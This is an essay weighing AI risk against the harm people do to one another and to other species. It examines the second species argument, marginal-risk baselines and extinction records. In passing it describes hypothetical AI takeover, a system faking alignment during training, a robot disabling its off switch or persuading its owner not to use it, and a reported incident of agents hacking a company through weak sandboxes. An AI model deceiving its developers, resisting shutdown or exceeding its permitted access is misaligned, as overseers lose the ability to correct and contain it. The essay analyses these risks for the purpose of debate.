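# Comparing the danger from AI with the danger people pose to one another

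## The question and the possible baselines

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare AI with humans. The second species argument, included in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, is that humans came to dominate other animals and wiped out many species because humans were more capable, so AI systems more capable than humans might do the same to them. But most of the deliberate harm that people suffer, including murder and war, comes from other people, who also built the nuclear arsenals. Cerf and Waytz, in *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans*, would therefore judge AI by a human standard rather than expect perfection.

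The two claims can both be true, but people may disagree about what follows from them. Someone struck by how much harm people have done to one another may answer that humanity already lives with that danger, and that AI deserves alarm only if it would be worse. The question is therefore whether AI is dangerous only if it would be worse for people than people already are for one another.

Comparing the danger from AI with the danger from people requires a baseline, which is the existing or expected danger to compare the new one with. "People" is too vague to be a baseline. The murder rate, the chance of a nuclear war and the character of a dictator are all facts about people, and each leads to a different comparison.

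### Terms

A misaligned AI is a system whose goals conflict with what people want from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert review of the evidence, describes misalignment as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms. Those humans could be the developer, the user, a community or society. The choice matters because an AI that follows a tyrant's orders exactly does what its user intends but acts against the intentions of almost everyone else.

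AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity against its will. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual story of how this might happen. Many future systems will probably pursue goals, and if those goals conflict with human interests, the systems may prefer a world they fully control. A clever system with such goals might fake good behaviour during and after training, then take power when it can. Writers also use the looser phrase "loss of control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that they typically mean takeover by capable, misaligned AI but often don't define "control", although humans could lose control in other ways.

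A human takeover is like an AI takeover, except that one person or a small group gains control, with or without the help of AI. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts among the most catastrophic outcomes both a global takeover by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's and an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of humans using AI, who could be Anthropic's own employees.

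Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in this sense in 2002, according to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, and Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Under either definition, whether an event qualifies depends on more than the number of deaths. A bloodless takeover that nobody could ever reverse might qualify, even though a war that killed a billion people probably would not if the survivors rebuilt.

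The wordings differ in a way that matters for AI, because Bostrom wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life" where Ord writes of humanity. A flourishing civilisation of machines that had replaced every human could therefore count as survival under a literal reading of Bostrom's wording but not of Ord's. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys further choices, including whether to define the loss by what humanity could have achieved or by the value one should have expected it to achieve. If humanity was likely to squander its potential anyway, the second measure gives a smaller loss.

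A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Murder and war have base rates, but AI takeover doesn't because it has never happened. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how risky a scenario would be without language models, mostly from base rates and case histories, and then estimates how much the models add. According to the paper, loss of control has no such starting figure. The absence of past takeovers is weak evidence of safety, because no AI system so far has had the ability to take over.

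Tail risk is the small chance of an outcome far worse than the usual ones. BloombergQuint's *Stop telling me how dangerous my bathtub is*, a column that Lawfare attributes to a writer named Fox, illustrates it by comparing household accidents with terrorism. Household accidents are many small, unrelated events, so their yearly toll is stable and easy to estimate. Terrorism has a "fat tail", meaning that besides the small incidents there are a few that kill hundreds or thousands. An average over quiet years can badly understate such a danger, since the total depends so heavily on the rare large events. Hendrycks, in *Safety engineering*, holds that any competent risk management has to consider these rare events.

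*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total. If *R₀* is the risk in the baseline and *R₁* is the risk once the new system is in use, the absolute risk is *R₁* and the marginal risk is *R₁ − R₀*. According to the paper, marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because one can often tell that a system makes things worse without knowing the chance of a catastrophe.

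But *R₀* depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack was 1% before modern AI, is 3% with the models now on sale, and would be 3.1% if one more company released its model. The absolute risk after that release would be 3.1%. The marginal risk would be 0.1 percentage points if the baseline is today's market and 2.1 points if it is the world before modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which of these baselines they use. If ten companies each add 0.1 points in turn, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total rises from 3% to 4%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this pattern and lists human performance among the baselines that developers have adopted.

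*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) usually favours measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creates a new one, such as an AI going rogue. It recommends stating the increase as a number of deaths rather than a percentage, since 5% more fatal heart attacks is far worse than 5% more fatal shark attacks.

### Five human baselines

The "human" baseline that Williams and colleagues list is human performance on specific tasks, but the phrase has a much broader meaning in arguments about catastrophe.

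| Baseline | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday violence and war | The deaths and injuries that people inflict on one another over a given period | Disasters without precedent; permanent losses that add little to a death toll |
| Extinction risk from human conflict | The chance that people destroy humanity themselves, for instance in a nuclear war | Takeovers that people survive; the effect of AI on the chance of such a conflict |
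| The values of future people | How far human values would move away from today's without AI | Whether the people now alive survive the change |
| A human who seizes power | How bad the world would be under that person or group, compared with an AI in the same position | How likely each kind of takeover is |
| A person doing the same job as the AI | Errors, bias or misconduct on a particular task | Harm outside the task; one fault repeated in many copies of a system |

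A single argument can use more than one baseline. Within four pages, Cerf and Waytz move from nuclear war to self-driving cars, and so from the chance of extinction to driving performance. A finding about one is poor evidence about the other.

Everyday violence has the most reliable numbers. Those for human extinction caused by people are much weaker, since it has never happened. With either baseline, it can also be unclear whether to attribute deaths to people or to AI. AI Impacts includes the argument that large projects have until now needed the labour of many people, which has held back any project that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. AI might let a handful of people carry out a project to destroy humanity. One analyst could count the resulting deaths as human violence and another could attribute them to AI, so the two could reach opposite conclusions about which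 danger is greater while agreeing on every fact. An honest comparison has to state in advance how it will classify such cases.

The future-people baseline comes from the economist Robin Hanson. *AI fear is mostly fear of future* argues that our descendants would hold very different values from ours even if nobody built AI. Such change in a society's values over generations, whether or not earlier generations would approve, is called value drift. Carlsmith, who reconstructs Hanson's position in an essay series on "otherness" and control, separates two fears that this baseline can blur. The first is that AIs would murder people, overthrow governments and seize property. The second is that AIs would pursue values that leave the future worth almost nothing. Value drift among humans is directly relevant to the second fear but much less relevant to the first, because a society's values can change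 radically without anyone being killed.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) uses the ruler baseline. It compares the kind of human who would actually seize the world with the kind of AI that would, since an average person or an average AI might never try. The comparison covers only how bad each takeover would be if it happened. To compare the risks, one must also multiply by how likely each takeover is, and the two likelihoods may be linked. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the link as a dilemma, in which a misaligned system powerful enough to dominate humanity might do so, while a system that faithfully serves a few people would give them unparalleled power. Some work that makes AI takeover less likely could therefore make human takeover more likely.

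The same-job baseline is the most familiar outside AI. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar baseline for the evaluation of tenders, the bids that firms submit for a contract. It compares the existing process, which uses two human evaluators, with a new one that pairs a human with an AI. The comparison covers 200 synthetic cases and looks at matters such as consistency, agreement and fairness. Using the human pair as the standard makes the test possible without an answer key, but if both pairs tend to favour the same unsuitable bidder, the comparison will show no added risk.

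### Larger, more urgent, acceptable

Even with the baseline fixed, the comparison can address three different questions: which danger is larger, which deserves more effort, and whether the added danger is acceptable. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

A dispute in 2023 concerned the difference between how large a risk is and how much effort it deserves. A group of AI technologists signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. It allowed that recent progress might have made extinction by a rogue AI more probable, but objected to putting that risk first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*,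 by contrast, argues that AI takeover deserves more effort, because it remains much more neglected than it should be despite getting increasing attention.

The three answers can differ. In a hypothetical town, ten people die on the main road each year. A firm wants to store chlorine near the centre, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill 2,000 people. That is an average of 0.2 deaths a year, so by expected deaths the road is fifty times as dangerous.

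The greater danger is not always the one to reduce first. The council has already made all the cheap improvements to the road, and spending another £1 million there would save an average of one life every ten years. A £50,000 valve on the chlorine tank would save as many lives by halving the chance of a leak. The council should buy the valve first, even though the road kills more people.

This leaves open whether the town should accept the tank, with or without the valve. If the firm could store the chlorine ten miles away for a little more money, the residents have good reason to refuse. If the chlorine purifies their drinking water and has to be close by, they may well agree. The residents put up with ten road deaths a year for the sake of having a road, so the firm can't argue from those deaths alone that they should accept a fifth of a death from the tank. Fox similarly points out that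 bathtubs, unlike terrorists, are useful.

The reply that people are the main danger to people is, on its face, a claim about the size of the danger. Concluding from it that the risk from AI is acceptable requires a further premise, roughly that a new danger is tolerable if it is smaller than an old one. That premise is controversial. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the similar idea that a developer may run a risk because others are already running similar ones. The premise seems most plausible where AI replaces the human danger, as when a self-driving car replaces a drunk driver. A misaligned AI able to seize power would not replace the world's armies or its murderers. Its risk would add to theirs, minus whatever human violence AI prevented.

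## The argument from human dominance over other species

The idea that machines might take power from people by being more intelligent is almost as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control eventually. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) gives the reasoning behind this forecast: humans have power over the world and over other species because of their intelligence, so if they build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

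Bostrom presented the comparison with apes to a wide audience in a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* Pound for pound, a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on what humans do than on what chimpanzees do. He argued that once machines are far more intelligent than people, the fate of humanity may likewise depend on the machines. He also used the comparison to answer the objection that people could just switch a dangerous machine off. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to wipe out humanity, and a human is easy enough to kill, but humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and he argued that a superintelligent machine would be better at this than humans are.

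In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell uses the example of gorillas, whose ancestors accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. He writes, in a passage that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces, "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." His "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines much more intelligent than themselves.

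The name "second species argument" comes from the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Ngo argues that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. He also argues that AI systems will eventually be better than people at the tasks involved, and that if they don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. This conclusion depends on the AI systems' motives, which the comparison between humans and apes can't establish.

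Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Three years later, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, he described it as the most succinct argument for AI risk but still very far from airtight.

### The argument in steps

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

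1. Humans dominate other animal species mainly because humans have superior cognitive and coordination abilities.
2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to those of humans.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

Humans dominate other animals in the fairly modest sense that human desires tend to prevail when the two conflict over the use of land. People don't control every mouse, and dominance in this sense doesn't require them to.

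The argument's conclusion is also about domination, not destruction. The version on AI Impacts' wiki has the stronger conclusion that humans would lose control of the future and that the future would lose most of its value. The claim about lost value needs separate support, because a dominated species can do well or badly.

Some critics think the comparison hides the reasoning it needs. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, complains that the gorilla example illustrates helplessness without establishing which capacities would make people helpless. He asks what the machine could do, and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. This is a fair demand, and the numbered steps make it easier to see where an answer is needed.

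### Why humans dominate other animals

Carlsmith, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, notes that a lone human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. A corresponding objection to the first premise, listed by AI Impacts, is that humans may owe their dominance to their ability to communicate and to store information in culture and artefacts, rather than to the cognitive abilities of individuals. The timing of human success supports this objection. Human brains were about as large 50,000 years ago as they are now, but nobody then had farms, metal tools or the power to decide the fate of the gorillas.

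In his talk, Bostrom accepts that technology is the immediate cause of human productivity but looks for what made technology possible. He compares Kanzi, an ape who learned 200 symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. Their brains are much alike, and only about 250,000 generations separate them from their last common ancestor, too few for complicated new machinery to evolve. He concludes that relatively minor changes must account for the difference between broken-off branches and intercontinental missiles. Elsewhere he attributes complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical and scientific advances to the brain.

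The two explanations are compatible. Apes lack the brains to build up a culture like ours, and humans with the right brains had little power until they had built one up. It seems that machines could have the cultural advantage as well as the individual one. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among AI systems to be important in the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Carlsmith points out that artificial systems are much easier to duplicate than brains, and that information passes between them more easily. Language models also begin by learning from an enormous quantity of human writing, so, unlike chimpanzees, they inherit much of the culture that is supposed to explain human success.

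But the objection does weaken one version of the argument, in which a single machine takes over through intelligence alone. If culture and technology explain human dominance, then intelligence without tools, money or allies brings little power. As Carlsmith says, the most powerful human actors are groups equipped with technology. An AI would therefore have to outdo countries and companies that have computers of their own.

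### Whether greater intelligence brings power

Among other animals, intelligence has little connection to dominance. AI Impacts observes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't appear to have dominated them. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. If superior intelligence were enough for one species to control another, there should be many examples across the animal kingdom, but humans seem to be the only one.

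One could reply that intelligence lets a species accumulate knowledge over generations and remake whole landscapes only after it passes a threshold, and that humans alone have passed it. Below the threshold, intelligence helps an animal find food or avoid predators. This would explain the elephants and the beetles, but it weakens the second premise, because humans are already above the threshold. A more intelligent newcomer would meet a species that also keeps records and makes weapons, and that had debated the newcomer for decades before it arrived. Chimpanzees did none of these things before humans appeared. The newcomer's advantage might therefore be more like a rich country's over a poor one than a human's over an ape.

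Defenders of the analogy can say that human intelligence is nowhere near a limit. Carlsmith lists constraints on the brain, such as running on about 20 watts and having to fit inside a skull. Bostrom notes that neurons fire perhaps 200 times a second while transistors switch billions of times, and that nerve signals travel at 100 metres a second at most while computer signals can travel at the speed of light. These figures are good evidence that minds far more capable than ours are possible. They are weaker evidence that the next increase in ability would add as much power as the step from other animals to humans did, because nobody has observed intelligence above the human level.

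Another difficulty is that intelligence isn't one quantity. A calculator, as AI Impacts notes, is better at arithmetic than anyone alive, but calculators have never dominated people. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, puts the calculator among the objections that hardly merit refutation. He gives more attention to the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans still dominate them.

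Russell's reply shows that a species can dominate without being superior in every respect, but the example of the calculator shows that superiority in some respects isn't enough. The abilities that matter are those that bring power. Carlsmith's report lists scientific research, business, military and political strategy, engineering, and persuasion. This list supplies part of the mechanism Brock asks for, because a system better than the best people at all of these could earn money, find weaknesses in its opponents' defences, and win human allies.

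Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is the best-known of those who don't expect such a system. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun told an audience in Seoul that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and rule because AI advances gradually in many fields.

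Gradual progress can still be fast. 虎嗅网's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports, citing data from the evaluator METR, that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months. At that rate, five years would bring ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. Slow progress also doesn't protect anyone by itself. Humans became dominant over hundreds of thousands of years, but the other apes had no means of using that time to protect themselves. People do have the means, so slow progress would help them if they used the time.

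### Whether AI is like a species

AI Impacts is right to put "species" in inverted commas, because AI systems don't mate or share a gene pool. Rival companies make them, and they run on chips and electricity that people provide.

Carlsmith's warning concerns agents more intelligent than humans, where an agent is a system that pursues objectives guided by a model of the world. He says the warning would apply in similar ways to new biological agents, so most of this biology is irrelevant. Agency matters because a system that only answered questions, however well, would not compete with people for anything, although a person might use its answers to do harm.

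Rivalry among powerful parties helps a weaker one only if at least one of the rivals has a reason to protect it. Humans never acted as a team against other animals, but farmers and loggers still cleared forests in countries that were often at war with one another. Having many AI systems with different goals, which some people find reassuring, would therefore not be enough to protect humans.

People already live alongside entities more capable than any individual. In discussing related arguments, AI Impacts asks why corporations, which are also highly competent agents with their own goals, aren't an existential risk. Carlsmith's answer is that human abilities constrain human organisations, and human values guide them, in ways that wouldn't apply to a fully non-human corporation. To do something monstrous, a company would have to find employees willing to do it. This difference between corporations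 and AI is real, but it fully applies only once AI can replace the employees.

### People shape AI, but chimpanzees did not shape humans

Carlsmith considers another disanalogy more important than the puzzle of the chimpanzees and the mice. Chimpanzees did not intentionally steer human evolution. If apes had been able to decide which early humans had children, humans would almost certainly have become less dangerous to them. People, by contrast, will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. Developers choose the training data and the tests, and they can discard a system they dislike or keep it away from bank accounts and laboratories.

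*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the argument that people bred dogs to serve them and will make AI to serve them too, which would make the dog a better comparison than the gorilla. Domestication does show that deliberate selection can change an animal's temperament. However, breeders worked with animals less intelligent than themselves, over many generations, and could get rid of the ones that bit. A sufficiently capable AI might work out what behavior its developers were looking for and fake it, which a wolf could not do.

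Controlling a process is also different from controlling its result. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Carlsmith finds such comparisons between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering", and he leaves open whether people's control over the process will be good enough. According to 虎嗅网, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that AI is more grown than designed and that the results of large-scale training surprise even its creators. People can still have a lot of influence over something they grow, but less than over something they assemble from parts they understand.

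Recent accidents fit both sides of this dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable" in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked, and he blames the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, people have ways of controlling AI that chimpanzees never had over humans, but one of the world's leading developers used them badly. How much safety people gain from designing AI depends on how well they design it, and we can't learn that from the history of apes.

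### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that even a far more capable AI would be no threat if it had no interest in power. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal has to come from somewhere else. Intelligence, they write, no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. In humans, that drive came from evolution. Our ancestors were often violent primates among whom social dominance led to reproductive success, and intelligence helped them achieve it. AI never went through natural selection, so it didn't need to evolve a survival instinct or an impulse to dominate.

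LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Orangutans are largely solitary, and females don't seek dominance. Males of both species fight over mates, which suggests to LeCun and Zador that the behaviour has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

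The evidence about elephants and orangutans is relevant to rank within a group, but the second species argument is about control over other species, which may have a different cause. People took the gorillas' forests because they wanted timber and farmland, not status. The point about clever people who don't rule has a similar weakness. A physicist and a president differ very little in ability compared with how much either differs from a gorilla, and both belong to the species that decides what happens to gorillas. A president's power also consists largely of other people's willingness to obey.

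A better reply to LeCun and Zador is that power is useful for almost any goal. Writers on AI call power an instrumental goal when an agent pursues it for the sake of something else. Russell argues that a machine will avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a fear of death, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". Carlsmith also builds his case on the hypothesis that sufficiently strategic agents will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power.

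In a public exchange with LeCun and Zador in 2019, Russell used the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Let *p* be the chance that someone switches it off on the way, and suppose that it otherwise always succeeds. If it leaves the off switch alone, its chance of success is 1 − *p*. If it can disable the switch without interfering with the errand, its chance of success is 1. So however small *p* is, the robot has a reason to disable the switch, even without hatred, pride or testosterone.

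Zador objected that acting against people is dangerous, since they may retaliate. To add this risk to the example, let *q* be the chance that the attempt to disable the switch fails. The robot then does better to disable the switch only if *q* is smaller than *p*. With a 1% chance of a shutdown and a 20% chance that people catch the robot and stop it, the robot should leave the switch alone. But *q* would probably fall as the robot became more capable. The same goal could make a weak system cooperative and a strong one dangerous, so good behaviour by weak systems is limited evidence about strong ones.

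LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, just as only a very foolish one would build a car without brakes. A designer could penalise the robot for touching the switch, and once it had delivered the coffee it would have no further reason to stay on. This answer is sensible for fetching coffee but less convincing for open-ended goals, such as making a company profitable, which are never finished. Russell also argues more broadly that people can't specify an objective completely and correctly. For example, a penalty for disabling the switch wouldn't stop the robot from talking its owner out of using it.

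LeCun is right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish for power. Ngo concedes nearly as much in the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, where he credits human success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence. The dispute is over whether training will produce systems with lasting, wide-ranging goals and, if it does, whether developers can reliably make those systems value restraint more than success.

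### From control to harm

If AI came to dominate people, it could harm them through hostility or indifference. A hostile AI would set out to hurt or remove people, perhaps because it saw them as a threat. An indifferent AI would pursue some other goal and harm people as a side effect.

Humans have been hostile to some animals. Farmers and governments deliberately wiped out wolves across much of western Europe and the United States because wolves killed livestock. But most animal losses came through indifference, as people turned habitats into farms and towns or killed prey faster than it could breed. A hunter means to kill an animal for its meat or tusks, without wanting to end the species. Few animals threaten people enough to be worth exterminating, but nearly all need land, water or food that people can use.

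*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) applies this argument to AI and argues that the risk comes from indifference rather than malevolence. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs, and they don't hesitate to destroy an anthill when building a motorway. A superintelligent AI might treat a city the same way.

Indifference from a stronger party is harmless only while that party has no use for what the weaker one lives on. Elon Musk used the chimpanzee comparison in an interview broadcast in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he said that people could hardly expect to control digital intelligence a million times greater than all biological intelligence, but that it might have little interest in ruling them, just as people don't usually go into the forest to interfere with chimpanzees.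 Yet chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people cleared the forest.

People also differ from ants and chimpanzees in that they could seriously threaten the stronger party, at least at first. During that period, they would be more like the wolves. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence trying to solve a difficult mathematical problem. It has no feelings about humans, but they might stop it before it finished, which gives it a reason to act against them. An AI could therefore form a hostile plan even if its goal had nothing to do with people.

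None of this makes destruction inevitable. AI Impacts objects that powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. But the colonial record is much bloodier than this suggests. 虎嗅网 draws the opposite lesson from the European conquest of Native Americans, who permanently lost control of their fate. Conquerors who spared people often wanted their labour and taxes, and had the same bodily needs as the people they ruled. An AI might not need workers or breathable air. Even if people survived, permanent AI control could still be an existential catastrophe.

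Relations between species also offer more hopeful analogies. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander near their young. The wolves leave the young alone and hunt rodents, which the monkeys' presence helps them find. Biologists call such an arrangement mutualism because both sides gain. People protect honeybees for their honey and pollination, even though bees sting, and mostly just avoid jellyfish. *What Will Be the Ultimate Relationship Between AI and Humans?* (Huffman, 2026) quotes the scientist William Haseltine, who writes that the possible outcomes "range from extinction to partnership".

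Mutualism lasts as long as each side offers something the other can't get more easily elsewhere. Horses worked alongside people for thousands of years, but their numbers in the United States fell steeply once people had tractors and cars. AI systems now depend on people to build chips and run power stations, but capable robots would reduce that dependence. However, people can talk to AI, which they could never do with bees or horses, so the two sides could discover exchanges that no pair of species has managed. The study of trade and law is more relevant than zoology to whether such bargains would hold.

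### Possibility, motive and probability

The second species argument is strongest against the idea that losing control to AI is impossible or absurd. Humans have already come to decide the fate of animals physically stronger than themselves, mostly without planning to, and the animals had no way to reverse it. If people build agents that are better than they are at research, strategy and persuasion, they can't assume they will stay in charge just because they have been so far.

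The analogy is much less useful for estimating how likely this is, because the answer depends on which cases one counts. Most species that humans have met still exist, but all the other great apes are endangered. Other kinds of human, such as the Neanderthals, are all extinct, though scientists still disagree about how far our own ancestors were to blame. The argument does not determine which of these groups people would resemble in a world with superhuman AI.

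In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He reached the original figure by assigning probabilities to six premises, including ones about the incentives to build these systems and the difficulty of giving them safe objectives. His estimate doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees, so someone could accept or reject it whatever they thought of that comparison.

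People who worry about AI seem to rely more on claims about its goals than on the intelligence gap between AI and humans alone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreement about AI risk, found 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. It found only 6, from 4 speakers, in which the intelligence gap by itself makes AI uncontrollable.

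Ngo is similarly most confident that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, and next most confident that such AI would gain control of humanity's future if it were autonomous and misaligned. He is less confident that its goals would be misaligned, and least confident that it would pursue large-scale goals of its own. The comparison with gorillas provides no evidence about the last two claims, because human goals came from evolution and the goals of AI will come from training.

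## What people have done to other species and to one another

The second species argument is based on what people have done to other animals, and the usual reply to it is based on what people have done to one another. There are plenty of figures for both, but biologists mostly count species while researchers who study crime and war count deaths, so comparing which record is worse requires common measures.

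### Recorded and unrecorded extinctions

The main list of extinct species is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) found 989 extinct species in the Red List data, when the IUCN had assessed about 163,000 species. By that count, about 0.6% of assessed species have died out since 1500, mostly because of people.

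The true figure is higher, partly because the IUCN often lists a species as extinct decades after the last one died. In July 2026 it added 15 animals (Fräßdorf, 2026, *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*). They include the brush-tailed bettong, a small Australian marsupial that nobody has recorded since the 1920s. Scientists did not describe three of the other newly listed marsupials until 2023, roughly sixty years or more after anyone last caught one. Many other species must have vanished before any scientist saw them.

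*Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (Cooke, Sayol and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many bird species disappeared this way. About 90% of recorded bird extinctions happened on islands, so the researchers modelled the number of extinct species known from fossils in each of 69 island groups, using the islands' environment and how thoroughly scientists had searched them. They then worked out how many extinct species scientists would know of if they had searched every island group as thoroughly as New Zealand.

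Adding these estimates to the fossil and written records gave a total of about 1,430 bird species lost over the last 126,000 years, or one in nine. Nobody has found any trace of 55% of them. The total is probably too low, because the researchers assumed that there were no undiscovered extinctions on continents. Extinctions were fastest around 1300, at about 80 times the natural rate, when people first settled Hawaii, the Marquesas and New Zealand. There were few settlers, but they cleared land and brought rats, pigs and dogs to islands whose birds had no defence against them.

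*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species lost over the same period, 80 of them since 1500. About 5,700 survive, so the known losses are around 6% of the total.

### The large mammals of the Ice Age

The largest animals did much worse than average. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal weighing a tonne or more survived. The extinct species include giant ground sloths, mammoths and a rhinoceros-sized marsupial. In *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*, Hatfield, Allen and colleagues estimate that 11% of all mammal genera (groups of closely related species) were lost, but 43% of the genera whose members weighed over 45 kilograms. They conclude that human-caused extinctions fall far short of those from the asteroid that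 ended the age of the dinosaurs, when about 76% of species died out, but have probably surpassed most extinction events since then.

Scientists still dispute how much people contributed to the loss of large animals. Temperatures changed quickly towards the end of the Ice Age, as people were spreading across the world. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period in North America as a guide to how many people and large animals were alive. If hunters caused the loss, the animals should have declined as the number of people grew. Three cases fitted this pattern, and five others fitted climate change better.

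In *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (2021), Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt reanalyzed the same data using a method designed to handle uncertainty in the dates. They found a relationship between animal numbers and climate, but none between animal numbers and human numbers. Critics objected that no accurate population measures exist for the crucial period, between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, and Stewart and colleagues defended their finding in a 2022 reply. If the critics are right, neither analysis can settle the matter.

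The worldwide evidence favours human responsibility for the extinctions of large animals. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) found that declines among the large animals that survived also followed the spread of *Homo sapiens* rather than changes in climate. Svenning and colleagues point out that the extinctions came at very different times in different regions, affected every climate from the Arctic to the tropics, and hit large animals far harder than small ones. A climate explanation would have to account for all of this, and for the survival of most of these animals through earlier ice ages and warm periods, which Cardini (2025) notes in *Destructive by nature?*.

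A more moderate view is that the cause varied by place. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, follows a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky, which attributes the losses in Australia and on most islands almost entirely to people, those in Eurasia mainly to climate, and those in North America mainly to people but partly to climate. Even on this view, there would probably have been no mass extinction of large animals if people had never arrived.

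Steinhardt also explains how a few hunters with stone weapons could have driven a whole species to extinction. Most predators can't, because they starve when their prey becomes rare, and the prey recovers. Because people eat almost anything, they could live on plants and smaller animals while still killing the occasional mammoth, so a shortage of mammoths did not reduce the number of hunters.

### Slower extinctions and smaller populations

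Recorded extinctions have become less frequent in many groups. Wiens and Saban found that 102 genera of plants and animals have died out since 1500, and that the worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s. Three-quarters of the lost genera lived only on islands. In a companion study of 912 extinct species, they found that losses of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago (described in Stolte 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*).

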